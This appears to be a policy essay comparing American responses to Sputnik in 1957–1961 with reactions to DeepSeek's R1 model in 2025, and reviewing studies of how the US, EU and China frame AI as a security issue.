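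Eisenhower tried to prevent the securitization of Sputnik. He told reporters on October 9 that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that it posed no additional threat. He and the National Security Council also ordered officials to play down any talk of a race, because they expected such talk to increase demand for one. These efforts failed. Many people took his calm as a sign that he was out of touch, and he couldn't publish much of the intelligence behind his calm, while his critics could point to a satellite that anyone with a radio could hear.

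### What Washington did

The main measures came within about a year.

| Measure | Date | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra defense appropriation** | Early 1958 | $1.3 billion requested | Speeding up existing missile programs |
| **Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA)** | February 1958 | About $520 million at first | Military research, initially on space and missile defense |
| **National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA)** | Law signed in July 1958; opened in October | About $100 million a year inherited from its predecessor agency | Civilian space program |
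| **National Defense Education Act** | September 1958 | About $1 billion over four years | Student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages |
| **Saturn rocket** | Authorized in 1958 | At least $500 million, by 1959 estimates | Launching very heavy payloads |

Eisenhower privately admitted that two-thirds of the $1.3 billion, or close to $900 million, was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need for acceleration." Most polls, however, suggested that the public was already fairly calm. He had wanted to leave the whole space program in the Defense Department, where he thought officials would be less tempted by expensive stunts. He accepted NASA partly because its supporters argued that a civilian agency would better protect the country's prestige.

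Little of this was exceptional by the Copenhagen School's strict test, because Congress held hearings, passed bills and voted money under its normal rules. Supporters of federal aid to education had tried for years to pass a broad bill, and they succeeded with the National Defense Education Act. The language of survival seems mainly to have helped them win ordinary legislative fights faster, although it is hard to say how much slower Congress would have been without it.

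### The missile gap

The mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union led in ICBMs became known as the "missile gap". *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA study by Bird and Bird, attributes the belief to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis and Soviet deception, as well as the real success of the first missile tests. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

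*Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists the forecasts that American agencies had made a year earlier of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected 50, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200. For 1963 the Air Force expected 700. It ran the American ICBM force and stood to gain the most from a large Soviet one, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. But self-interest can't fully explain the high forecasts, since the CIA had no missiles to buy and its forecast was also far too high. The agencies had seen only a few test flights and had rough estimates of what Soviet factories could produce.

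Analysts found it hard to prove the absence of missiles, because a photograph of one empty forest doesn't show that there are none in the next. U-2 spy planes had photographed the test sites but only a small part of the area where missiles might be, and Eisenhower suspended the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights together. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing.

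In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Even the low end was too high if the Soviet Union had only the four missiles that Emery-Xu and colleagues report. Bird and Bird conclude that the missile gap favored the United States by 1961 and probably from 1959. The Soviet threat to Europe was real, however. The September estimate also counted 250 to 300 medium-range missile launchers, most of them within range of America's allies.

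By then the belief had led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programs, and John F. Kennedy had won the presidency in 1960 with a campaign about American decline. Khrushchev's deception had made the Soviet Union look stronger for a few years, but it had also led to a much larger American arsenal.

### Security or prestige?

Officials learned little about Soviet weapons from Sputnik, yet they responded with a space race. Barnhart attributes this to prestige, which a state has when everyone believes that everyone else admires it for some quality. A secret weapon can improve a country's security without improving its reputation, so states competing for prestige favor feats that are visible, hard for others to copy and easy for people without technical training to understand.

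The events of 1957 fit this account well. The satellite in October caused the uproar, even though the missile test in August mattered more militarily. In December the administration launched a Vanguard rocket despite scientists' warnings, and it exploded two seconds after liftoff in front of the world's press. The Army launched the first American satellite, Explorer I, the following month. Eisenhower would have preferred to compete in areas where the United States was already strong, such as industry, farming or the value of the dollar, but he came to support the Saturn rocket because he thought only a big rocket would have a "major psychological effect."

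By 1960 the United States had launched more and better satellites than the Soviet Union, but foreign audiences were not impressed. In 1961 Kennedy went further and chose a moon landing. He later said he would have preferred something more useful, such as desalinating seawater, if it had been just as dramatic. Spending on space and technology rose to more than 4% of the federal budget.

Prestige and security are hard to separate, as Barnhart acknowledges. Two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) found that American prestige had been severely damaged and that allies were worried about the military balance. An ally that doubts American strength may look for protection elsewhere, which is a security problem. Prestige explains NASA and the moon landing better than it explains the missile programs, although Eisenhower's remark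 about the $1.3 billion suggests that appearances mattered there too. In terms of the race models, prestige makes coming second worse even when the technology gives the winner little military advantage.

### Cooperation in the same years

While Congress was paying for missiles, the American and Soviet governments were also negotiating limits on nuclear weapons tests. The alarm behind these talks predated Sputnik. In 1954, radioactive fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific hit a Japanese fishing boat, and protests against testing had since spread around the world. At disarmament talks in London in 1957, both American and Soviet diplomats suggested a test ban as a first step, according to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. They disagreed about whether a system for detecting violations had to come first.

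Sputnik indirectly helped the case for a nuclear test ban. Eisenhower responded by giving his scientific advisers a stronger position. In *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, Burr and Montford (2003) credit them with making a serious case that a ban was desirable and that outsiders could verify it. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon, which both wanted to keep testing, had dominated the debate. The advisers' motives were partly competitive, since they also thought a halt to testing would preserve an American technical lead.

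The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing a large series. That summer, experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret explosions. They agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to 1 kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground ones down to 5 kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the others did too. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried through a last round of tests, then stopped for nearly three years.

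A permanent ban proved much harder. The Geneva experts had had data from only one underground explosion, and new American tests suggested that small ones were harder to identify than they had thought. In late 1959 scientists from the two sides argued over how to convert an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, into its seismic magnitude M:

- **American formula:** M = 3.65 + log Y
- **Soviet formula:** M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

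For a 1-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. Because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, monitors would have had to distinguish such a test from about 25,000 earthquakes a year on the American figures, but only 3,000 on the Soviet ones. No scientist on either side departed from their own side's position on the main technical disputes. Burr and Montford write that the American worry about telling explosions from earthquakes later proved mistaken.

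The missile gap also hindered the negotiations. Eisenhower resumed the U-2 flights because he was under pressure to find out how many missiles the Soviets had, and on May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down one of the planes. Negotiators had been close to a limited agreement and might have completed it at a summit in Paris two weeks later, but the incident ended that chance. Khrushchev also had a reason to keep inspectors out, since they could have exposed the bluff that had frightened Americans. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

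The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on September 1, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed two weeks later. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* recounts that when each side prepared more tests in 1962, it described them as a reaction to the other's. A treaty in 1963 banned tests everywhere except underground, which reduced fallout but let the arms competition continue.

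The Antarctic Treaty owed even less to Sputnik. Shapley, in *Antarctic Treaty*, traces it to Australia's fear that the Soviets would keep their Antarctic stations and claim territory after the International Geophysical Year, a scientific program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958 and included Sputnik. The Australian foreign minister raised the problem in 1955 and in March 1957 pressed the United States to act. The United States invited the other countries to negotiate in May 1958, and twelve countries signed the treaty on December 1, 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions, sets aside territorial claims and lets each party inspect the others' stations. The Soviets could accept inspectors in Antarctica because they had no missile program there to hide. Beck credits the success partly to the habit of scientific cooperation and progress in the test ban talks, and partly to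 what each country stood to lose without a treaty.

Sputnik is therefore weak evidence about what happens when people warn that a technology threatens everyone. Critics in Congress feared a Soviet lead, and none of them argued that the rocket also endangered the Soviet Union. Even then, Eisenhower and Johnson disagreed about whether Sputnik called for a race. Fallout from nuclear tests is a closer comparison, because it could harm the citizens of the countries doing the testing. In the same years, the United States and the Soviet Union responded to alarm about fallout with a conference and a pause in testing, though their rivalry eventually ended the pause.

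## What happened after DeepSeek was called a Sputnik moment?

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, one of the best American models of the time, and DeepSeek appeared to have built it for a tiny fraction of the usual cost. A week later, technology stocks fell sharply, and American investors and politicians compared R1 to Sputnik.

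R1 was a capability signal, a demonstration of what a system can do. DeepSeek didn't warn that its model could harm everyone, and alarmed Americans mostly feared losing their lead. The episode is therefore good evidence of how a race signal spreads and what governments do with it, but not of whether a danger signal turns into a race signal.

### A week's delay

R1's release caused little stir outside the industry. DeepSeek had published V3, the model underlying R1, in December. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that close analysts had followed the company, though the wider American debate had not. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), which models how interest in R1 spread there, dates the event to January 27 because mainstream attention peaked then. By that Monday, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. Nvidia, the main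 supplier of AI chips, lost about $590 billion in market value that day, at the time the largest one-day loss of any company in American history. The Soviet missile test of August 1957, like R1's release, had drawn less attention than the event that followed it, the launch of Sputnik.

The Sputnik comparison was circulating before trading opened in New York that morning. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reported a post by Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

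Investors and politicians drew nearly opposite lessons from R1. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary by Huw Roberts for the British defense think tank RUSI, gives two reasons for the crash. R1 suggested that companies needed less computing power than the market had assumed, and that American firms faced stronger Chinese competition. The first reason implied that American companies had been spending too much. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher quoted in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), said that paying ten times as much to be at the frontier wouldn't be worth it if followers could cheaply capture most of the gains. Most politicians focused only on Chinese competition and called for a greater effort.

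### What R1 cost

Much of the shock came from a cost figure of $5.6 million, which Roberts compares with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The figure covered the final training run of V3, the model DeepSeek later turned into R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In September 2025 the company reported in the journal *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000.

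Neither number includes salaries, earlier experiments or the data centers that DeepSeek owned. *A “DeepSeek Moment”?* (Pajot, 2025), a memo for the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), cites a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had 10,000 of Nvidia's advanced H100 chips and that its equipment would have required $1.6 billion in investment. The low figure is the cost of using some chips for a few weeks, while the high figure is the cost of owning a large stock of them. Many people compared DeepSeek's cost of use with American companies' cost of ownership, which made the gap look far larger than it was. But the savings seem to have been real, since DeepSeek divided its model into specialized parts and ran only the relevant ones for each query.

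The dispute about chips mattered more for policy. DeepSeek said it had trained on Nvidia's H800, a weaker chip made for China to comply with American export rules. The United States also banned sales of the H800 in October 2023, but according to Roberts, DeepSeek had already bought its supply. If DeepSeek also had H100s, as SemiAnalysis claimed, it may have obtained them through smugglers. Pajot thinks both possibilities cast doubt on the controls. Smuggling does seem to, but legal purchases made before a ban are weak evidence about whether the ban will work. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far cut China's training capacity by only 10% to 15% and might need another year or two to have their full effect. DeepSeek's own founder had called access to chips the company's biggest problem.

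### What each speaker wanted

The most prominent people who raised the alarm asked for different things, and most had wanted them before R1.

| Speaker | Description of R1 | Request | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marc Andreessen**, investor | "AI's Sputnik moment" | Open models and light regulation, in an essay from his firm | His firm invests in AI startups |
| **Donald Trump**, president | A "wake-up call" for industry, and possibly good news | More competitive American companies | He had just promoted a $500 billion data center project and promised deregulation |
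| **David Sacks**, White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | Proof that the race would be "very competitive" | No complacency and no return to Biden's AI rules | A venture capitalist defending one of the administration's first decisions |
| **Chuck Schumer**, Democratic leader in the Senate | A "Sputnik moment", in other people's words | Bipartisan legislation and investment | He had made AI a priority while his party controlled the Senate |
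| **John Thune**, Republican leader in the Senate | A "wake-up call" | That the country "step up our game" | He had sponsored his own AI bill |

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a short speech in the Congressional Record for January 27, Schumer said that R1 showed he had been right to work on AI in the previous Congress. According to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he went further the next day, saying that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind economically, militarily, scientifically and educationally. He added that DeepSeek was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached AGI first, but he did not name a bill or a sum of money.

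Thune's remark, quoted in R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 1*, was even vaguer. He supported some regulation. ARI, an advocacy group that welcomed his election as majority leader, says one of his bills would have created a certification process for AI systems with a critical impact, though he called his approach "light-touch".

Andreessen only made a comparison in his post, but his firm soon used it to argue for specific policies. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, published four days after the crash, Rampell (2025) argues that the Sputnik analogy probably understates the event. He reasons that rockets are mainly weapons, whereas AI might one day supply most of the information people consume, so whoever controls it could decide how it answers a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre. He therefore concludes that the United States should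 embrace open innovation and keep regulatory burdens low. He also accuses the Biden administration of trying to bar open models, though Biden's order didn't ban anyone from releasing a model openly.

Sacks similarly cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, arguing that China had not imposed comparable rules on its own companies. But Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. On January 31 Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted that people would use DeepSeek as a reason to eliminate domestic oversight, which Sacks and Rampell had already begun to do.

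Having a stake in a claim doesn't make it false, and Schumer and Sacks might both have been sincere. But if the shock had changed many minds, some of these people would probably have asked for something they had previously opposed. Trump's reaction was the closest to unexpected. He suggested that cheaper AI could be good news, and Townhall quotes him saying that American companies might now spend less and still come up with the same solution.

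### Did Congress treat it as an emergency?

The next part of the Copenhagen School's test is what the speakers presented as under threat. For Trump it was the position of American industries, and for Schumer it was American leadership in nearly everything, which is closer to a claim about national survival but still short of one. Senator Josh Hawley came closer. On January 29, his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025) announced a bill to cut ties between the American and Chinese AI industries. It called China the "greatest adversary" of the United States and warned that money and data flowing into Chinese AI would be used against Americans.

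Congress was the most important audience, and its members were interested but not panicked. Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reports that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wasn't sure R1 was as powerful as DeepSeek said. John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, relayed a suggestion that China might be lying. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thought the United States was "on the right track" but wanted incentives to build more at home.

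Lawmakers also disagreed about what to do, though members of both parties saw a security threat, according to NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers*. Cornyn welcomed DeepSeek's open release of its model because American companies could build on it. Warner worried about what China could do with open software. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, blamed Biden's policies for impeding American companies.

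Politicians in both parties agreed that the United States had to win. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell calling for victory over China at a Senate hearing in May 2025, and argues that this framing led Washington to sacrifice regulation. But the same paper quotes Biden's farewell address of January 15, before R1's release, in which he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China’s DeepSeek Moment, Part 3* recounts that a bipartisan House task force had also urged the country to protect its lead in late 2024. R1 therefore reinforced a consensus that already existed.

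The consensus that there was a race with China evidently didn't lead senators to support every measure meant to win it, either. Cruz championed a provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years, and he presented it partly as a way to beat China. On July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

### What was already under way

Several of the most important measures that people associate with the DeepSeek shock began before the crash of January 27.

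| Measure | Date | Before or after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| **Limits on advanced chip exports to China** | From October 2022 | Before |
| **"Diffusion rule" limiting chip exports to most countries** | January 2025, just before Biden left office | Before |
| **Stargate, a privately funded plan for $500 billion of data centers** | January 21 | Before |
| **Order to write an AI Action Plan** | January 23 | Before |
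| **Hawley's bill to separate the two AI industries** | January 29 | After |
| **Restrictions on DeepSeek's app in several countries** | From late January | After |
| **House Select Committee's report on DeepSeek** | April | After |
| **License requirement for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip** | April | After |
| **AI Action Plan** | July 23 | After, but on a schedule set before |

The race rhetoric also predated the crash. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told Trump that America must win "the AI War." It ran the day after the inauguration, six days before the crash, with a letter containing a five-point plan. China, too, was spending on AI before R1's success. Pajot cites a report published on January 20, the day of R1's release, that described a new $8.2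 billion Chinese AI fund.

The restrictions on the app were clearly a response to DeepSeek. Pajot lists attempts to ban it in Australia, South Korea, Italy, Taiwan and the United States, but not all of them were securitization. Brown notes in *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms* that Australia's government identified the app as a threat to national security. Italy's data protection authority acted under privacy law, which is ordinary regulation. DeepSeek stored users' data in China, where the law can compel companies to give it to the state, so some caution on official devices made sense whether or not R1 had changed the balance of power.

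Export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip are the best candidate for an important competitive measure that DeepSeek helped to bring about. In the week of the crash, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China asked the national security adviser to consider restricting the chips DeepSeek relied on, according to FGS Global (2025), a consultancy. They also wanted tighter control of shipments through countries from which chips might reach China. In April the administration began to require licenses to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules.

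The administration then largely reversed course. It withdrew the diffusion rule in May and said in July that it would let Nvidia sell the H20 in China after all. In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% cut, according to a CNBC report cited in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also mentions the repeated loosening of these controls. It would be hard to explain why the government soon allowed China to buy better chips if DeepSeek had convinced Washington that chips were a matter of survival.

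One reason is that people used race language to argue for both policies. Those who wanted tighter controls said China was catching up with American chips, and those who wanted looser ones said controls drove Chinese companies to build their own. Nvidia, for which China was an essential market, lobbied for looser controls. Even Trump's January 27 threat to impose tariffs of up to 100% on Taiwanese chips was in tension with his own plans, as Trager told Meyer, because the tariffs would have made American data centers more expensive.

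### The AI Action Plan

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 looks at first like a counterpart to the laws passed after Sputnik in 1958. Its title begins with "Winning the Race", and its introduction compares AI to the space race. It recommends more than 90 federal actions, including speeding up permits for data centers, reducing regulation, encouraging open models, improving enforcement of chip controls, and exporting American AI to allies.

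But Trump had ordered the plan on January 23 and given his advisers 180 days, so it was due in July with or without DeepSeek. DeepSeek might still have influenced its contents. On January 30 the law firm Mintz (2025) suggested that R1 cast doubt on the administration's planned hands-off approach, and reported that lawmakers and companies wanted tighter export controls and clearer federal standards. The administration kept its hands-off approach, so DeepSeek seems to have changed little on the largest question, how much to regulate AI.

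The plan's support for open models is more plausibly an effect of R1. R1 was the leading open model, and it made American restrictions on such models look futile, since anyone could download a Chinese one. The plan also calls for the government to test Chinese models for censorship and propaganda, a concern that DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen had made concrete. Yet Andreessen's firm and others had argued for open models well before R1, so the officials who wrote the plan could have decided to support them anyway.

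Other groups also used the event to advance existing proposals. At a House hearing on DeepSeek in April, Fist, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, asked whether R1 had been a Sputnik moment and then recommended policies on research, energy and talent. Many of them came from his institute's submission to the Action Plan. This is a normal way to influence policy, and the proposals may have been good, but it makes the effects of the shock difficult to identify.

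The plan's purpose was competitive, but parts of it would also help other countries. For example, it supports research into how AI models work and how to control them, and any country could use the published results. None of the main measures of these six months committed the United States and China to shared limits, and there was little reason to expect any to do so, since R1 had not revealed a danger to both countries.

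### Did the label fit?

Critics of the Sputnik label had strong technical arguments. Roberts defines a Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses the United States, and he didn't think DeepSeek had done so. Western companies already knew many of its techniques and could copy the rest from its open model, while using more computing power. In *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies adds that Sputnik owed little to American technology, whereas R1 ran on American chips and drew on American research. Atalan also contrasts Sputnik, a single demonstration, with AI, where each side keeps improving on the other's work.

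Pajot calls the Sputnik comparison disproportionate because R1 optimized existing technology and was not a scientific breakthrough. He goes further than the other two in questioning whether the alarm was sincere. He likens it to the "feigned surprise" at a Huawei phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in 2023, and warns that large technology companies might exploit the panic to demand deregulation or a privileged position. He also notes that American researchers soon built a reasoning model for less than $50 and almost nobody cared, which suggests to him that DeepSeek's nationality caused more concern than its low costs. His comparison between the two models is loose, since the $50 paid only for additional training of an existing model, and the cheaper model appeared after R1, when cheap reasoning models were no longer a surprise.

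People who accepted the label usually defined it differently. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House committee that his "worst fears" had come true. Ten months earlier, he had told Congress that the country was lucky not to have to worry about a Chinese surprise of this kind. Thierer's definition rested on the surprise and the fact that China now had a competitive model. He pointed out that the Chinese company Alibaba released another model only days later.

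The two sides therefore disagreed less about the facts than it seemed. If a Sputnik moment requires the rival to have overtaken the United States, R1 wasn't one, and Sputnik itself may not have been either, given how strong the American position in rockets was. If it only requires people to use a rival's success to argue for mobilization, R1 was one, although much less mobilization followed than in 1958. A year after R1's release, the commentator Siegler, in *DeepSought*, called it a Sputnik moment that "sputtered", though he thought it had still taught the industry something.

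Atalan and Roberts rejected the label for R1, but both still saw AI as a race and thought a real Sputnik moment could come later. Atalan advised Washington against retaliating by reflex and wanted narrower export controls. He also wrote that China's next breakthrough could become such a moment unless the United States invested more in AI infrastructure, supported open models and reformed its controls. Roberts wrote that one could come through the gradual spread of cheap Chinese AI across the economy or through success with a different approach, such as AI modeled on the brain.

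### Four readings of one chip

The fullest comparison of American and Chinese reactions comes from Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, an article about their study *AI is Discursive, AI is Material*. They examined how four bodies of text discussed DeepSeek in the months after the release. Two were official, from the US government and from Xinhuanet, the website of China's state news agency. The others came from users of Reddit and of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Each group had its own dominant view of the Nvidia chips behind R1:

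- **US government:** a chokepoint that leaks. A report by the House Select Committee on China accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore.
- **Xinhuanet:** a blockade that failed. One article said that the United States was trying to strangle Chinese industry and that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that chip controls could stop Chinese AI.
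- **Reddit:** a reason to buy or sell Nvidia's shares.
- **Zhihu:** a continuing dependence. Engineers cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

Neither the Reddit users nor the Zhihu users were mainly concerned with national survival. They aren't representative of their countries, so this is weaker evidence than the 1957 polls, but it supports the same conclusion.

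Liu and Widder argue that talk of an AI race helps produce the race. Governments use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, which people then cite as proof that the race exists, and the cycle repeats. Liu and Widder call this cycle "discursive-material articulation". Their clearest example is Nvidia's H800, a weaker chip the company made in response to American export controls. A Chinese company did well with it, and American officials treated that success as a reason for more controls.

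They find a similar cycle in the belief that AI improves mainly through more computing power. People fund data centers because they hold this belief, then treat the data centers as evidence that they were right. R1 might have broken this cycle, because it needed much less computing power than people assumed its rivals needed. Instead, American officials argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build quickly and dominate energy production. On January 27, politicians had likewise treated R1 as a reason to try harder, although investors took it as a reason to spend less.

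Officials could have had an economic reason for building more data centers, rather than a circular one. If AI becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that demand for chips rises, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. Rampell, Atalan and Pajot all raised this possibility within two months of the crash.

The cycle also fits some events better than others. The Select Committee's report followed it closely, and the H20 restrictions of April 2025 arguably did too. The later decisions to sell China better chips did not, unless they count as a different strategy for winning the same race. Comparing texts can show which stories circulated and which measures they were used to justify, but not whether an official approved a measure because of the story or would have refused without it.

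China's actions raise the same problem. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, Xi Jinping urged a nationwide mobilization in April 2025 for self-reliance in AI, from chips to software. Xi had reason to want independence from American chips before anybody mentioned Sputnik, though an American who already believed in the race could have cited his call as proof. According to an analysis from Harvard Kennedy School, the export controls of 2022 created an "acute sense of urgency" among Chinese companies, and domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from less than 10% to nearly 50% in three years. The analysis also reports that DeepSeek later optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips. China seems to have responded mainly to what the United States did, and much less to what American politicians said about R1.

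### A safety flaw as a reason to lead

R1 did raise a safety concern. According to Pajot, security researchers found that users could easily bypass its safeguards and that it could help them write malicious software. These flaws could have hurt people in any country, including China.

At the April hearing, a member of the House committee treated the lack of safeguards as a reason to compete with China. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, the member argued that Chinese AI blocked answers about Tiananmen Square but not malicious uses, that it must not dominate the world market, and that the United States should therefore develop the most advanced systems under light regulation. In August, a group of senators likewise went beyond security flaws in a letter to the commerce secretary, alleging that DeepSeek helped China's military and intelligence services (Senator Young's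 office, 2025).

This resembles the mechanism in which people treat a warning of danger as a reason to race. But the dangerous product was Chinese, so the warning was also about a country that the lawmakers had seen as a rival for years. A better test would be a case in which an American company warned that its own model was dangerous.

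## How do governments already handle AI as a security matter?

Governments were treating AI as a security matter long before DeepSeek released R1, mostly in strategy papers, investment rules and the remits of technical agencies. These documents are a better guide than a week of alarmed speeches to how officials describe AI in ordinary times and which emergency powers they have used.

### How American officials talk about AI

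Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and CNN and The New York Times. They labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary". Some codes came from securitization theory, and they added others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together.

"Security" appeared 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. The pairings are more informative than these totals, which mean little by themselves because a long report adds far more to them than a one-sentence statement does.

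| | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security** | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| **Control** | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| **Regulation** | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| **Militarization** | 27 | 11 | 18 |

"Risk" is about three times as common as "threat", so by chance it would pair with any other code about three times as often. It actually pairs with "regulation" nine times as often as "threat" does, but with "security" only 1.6 times as often. People who wrote about risks tended to write about rules, and they almost never discussed rules and adversaries together.

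Within the government, the choice of words varied by agency. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, "militarization" made up 10.7% of all codings and "regulation" 3.3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, "militarization" made up 1.6% and "regulation" 20.3%. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department statement, didn't use security framing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an agency's mandate largely explains its language, since defense bodies look for adversaries and civilian departments look for things to regulate.

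They also consider a rival explanation, that the language depends on who is president. Most of the threat-oriented documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-oriented ones from Biden's. They call the evidence for this inconclusive, partly because a Trump order from 2020 treated national security as a secondary matter. Their main comparison can't settle the question, because the commission's report and Biden's order differ in mandate, president and year.

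Most of the technical bodies presented humanity as the thing under threat. The clearest examples are three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of Chinese and Western scientists in 2023 and 2024. The statements called for international governance and repeatedly described the risk as catastrophic. The exceptions were Aschenbrenner's essay and Project 2025, a conservative policy program that fits oddly in a group of technical texts.

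The sample is small, and the researchers looked for government documents that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the study can't show how much of American AI policy uses such language. Word counts reflect a document's subject as well as its framing. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of the codings in a Congressional Research Service report, but the report was about AI and national security, and explaining military AI to legislators is different from asking them for exceptional measures. The official texts also predate Trump's second term.

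Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk management partly because they see it as a step toward ordinary politics. They argue that threat framing diverts money to narrow strategic interests and prolongs a sense of crisis. In one proposal they cite, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. But they coded what people said and did not track which measures followed, so their preference rests more on theory and examples than on their counts of those statements.

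### What "safety" means in three capitals

Officials in different countries can also use the same word for different problems. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025. It links words that appear within 15 words of each other and scores each pair by how much more often they appear together than chance would predict, from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (always together).

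In the European texts, the closest neighbor of "safety" was "health" (0.52), a word from product law. In the American texts, it was "robustness" (0.38), an engineering term. In the Chinese texts, the closest neighbor of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name: a product to certify, a system to improve, and a part of social infrastructure that the state must keep stable.

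That conclusion is stronger than the method can support, because texts written for different purposes will use different vocabularies even if their authors agree about the technology. The most influential words in the American network were "education", "employment" and "finance", which suggests that civilian policy dominated the collection. Texts on export controls and investment rules would probably have made the American position look more hostile. Still, the comparison gives reason to expect misunderstandings over any international warning about "AI safety", since a European official might think of certification while a Chinese official thinks of public order.

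The European Union has also debated how far security should shape AI rules. *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) describes how security concerns entered areas that officials had regulated for commercial reasons. It leaves open whether this divides countries, since governments that fear an arms race may become keener on international agreements. In 2024, legislators largely avoided the debate in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, by exempting systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

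### Why Beijing needs persuasion

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that China's central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. If so, securitization is useful even to a one-party state, which might seem able to rely on orders alone. Zeng thinks this language is persuasive because of old anxieties about technological backwardness, the Party's concern for its own survival, and competition with other powers. He also warns that securitization may backfire by turning China's AI industry inward.

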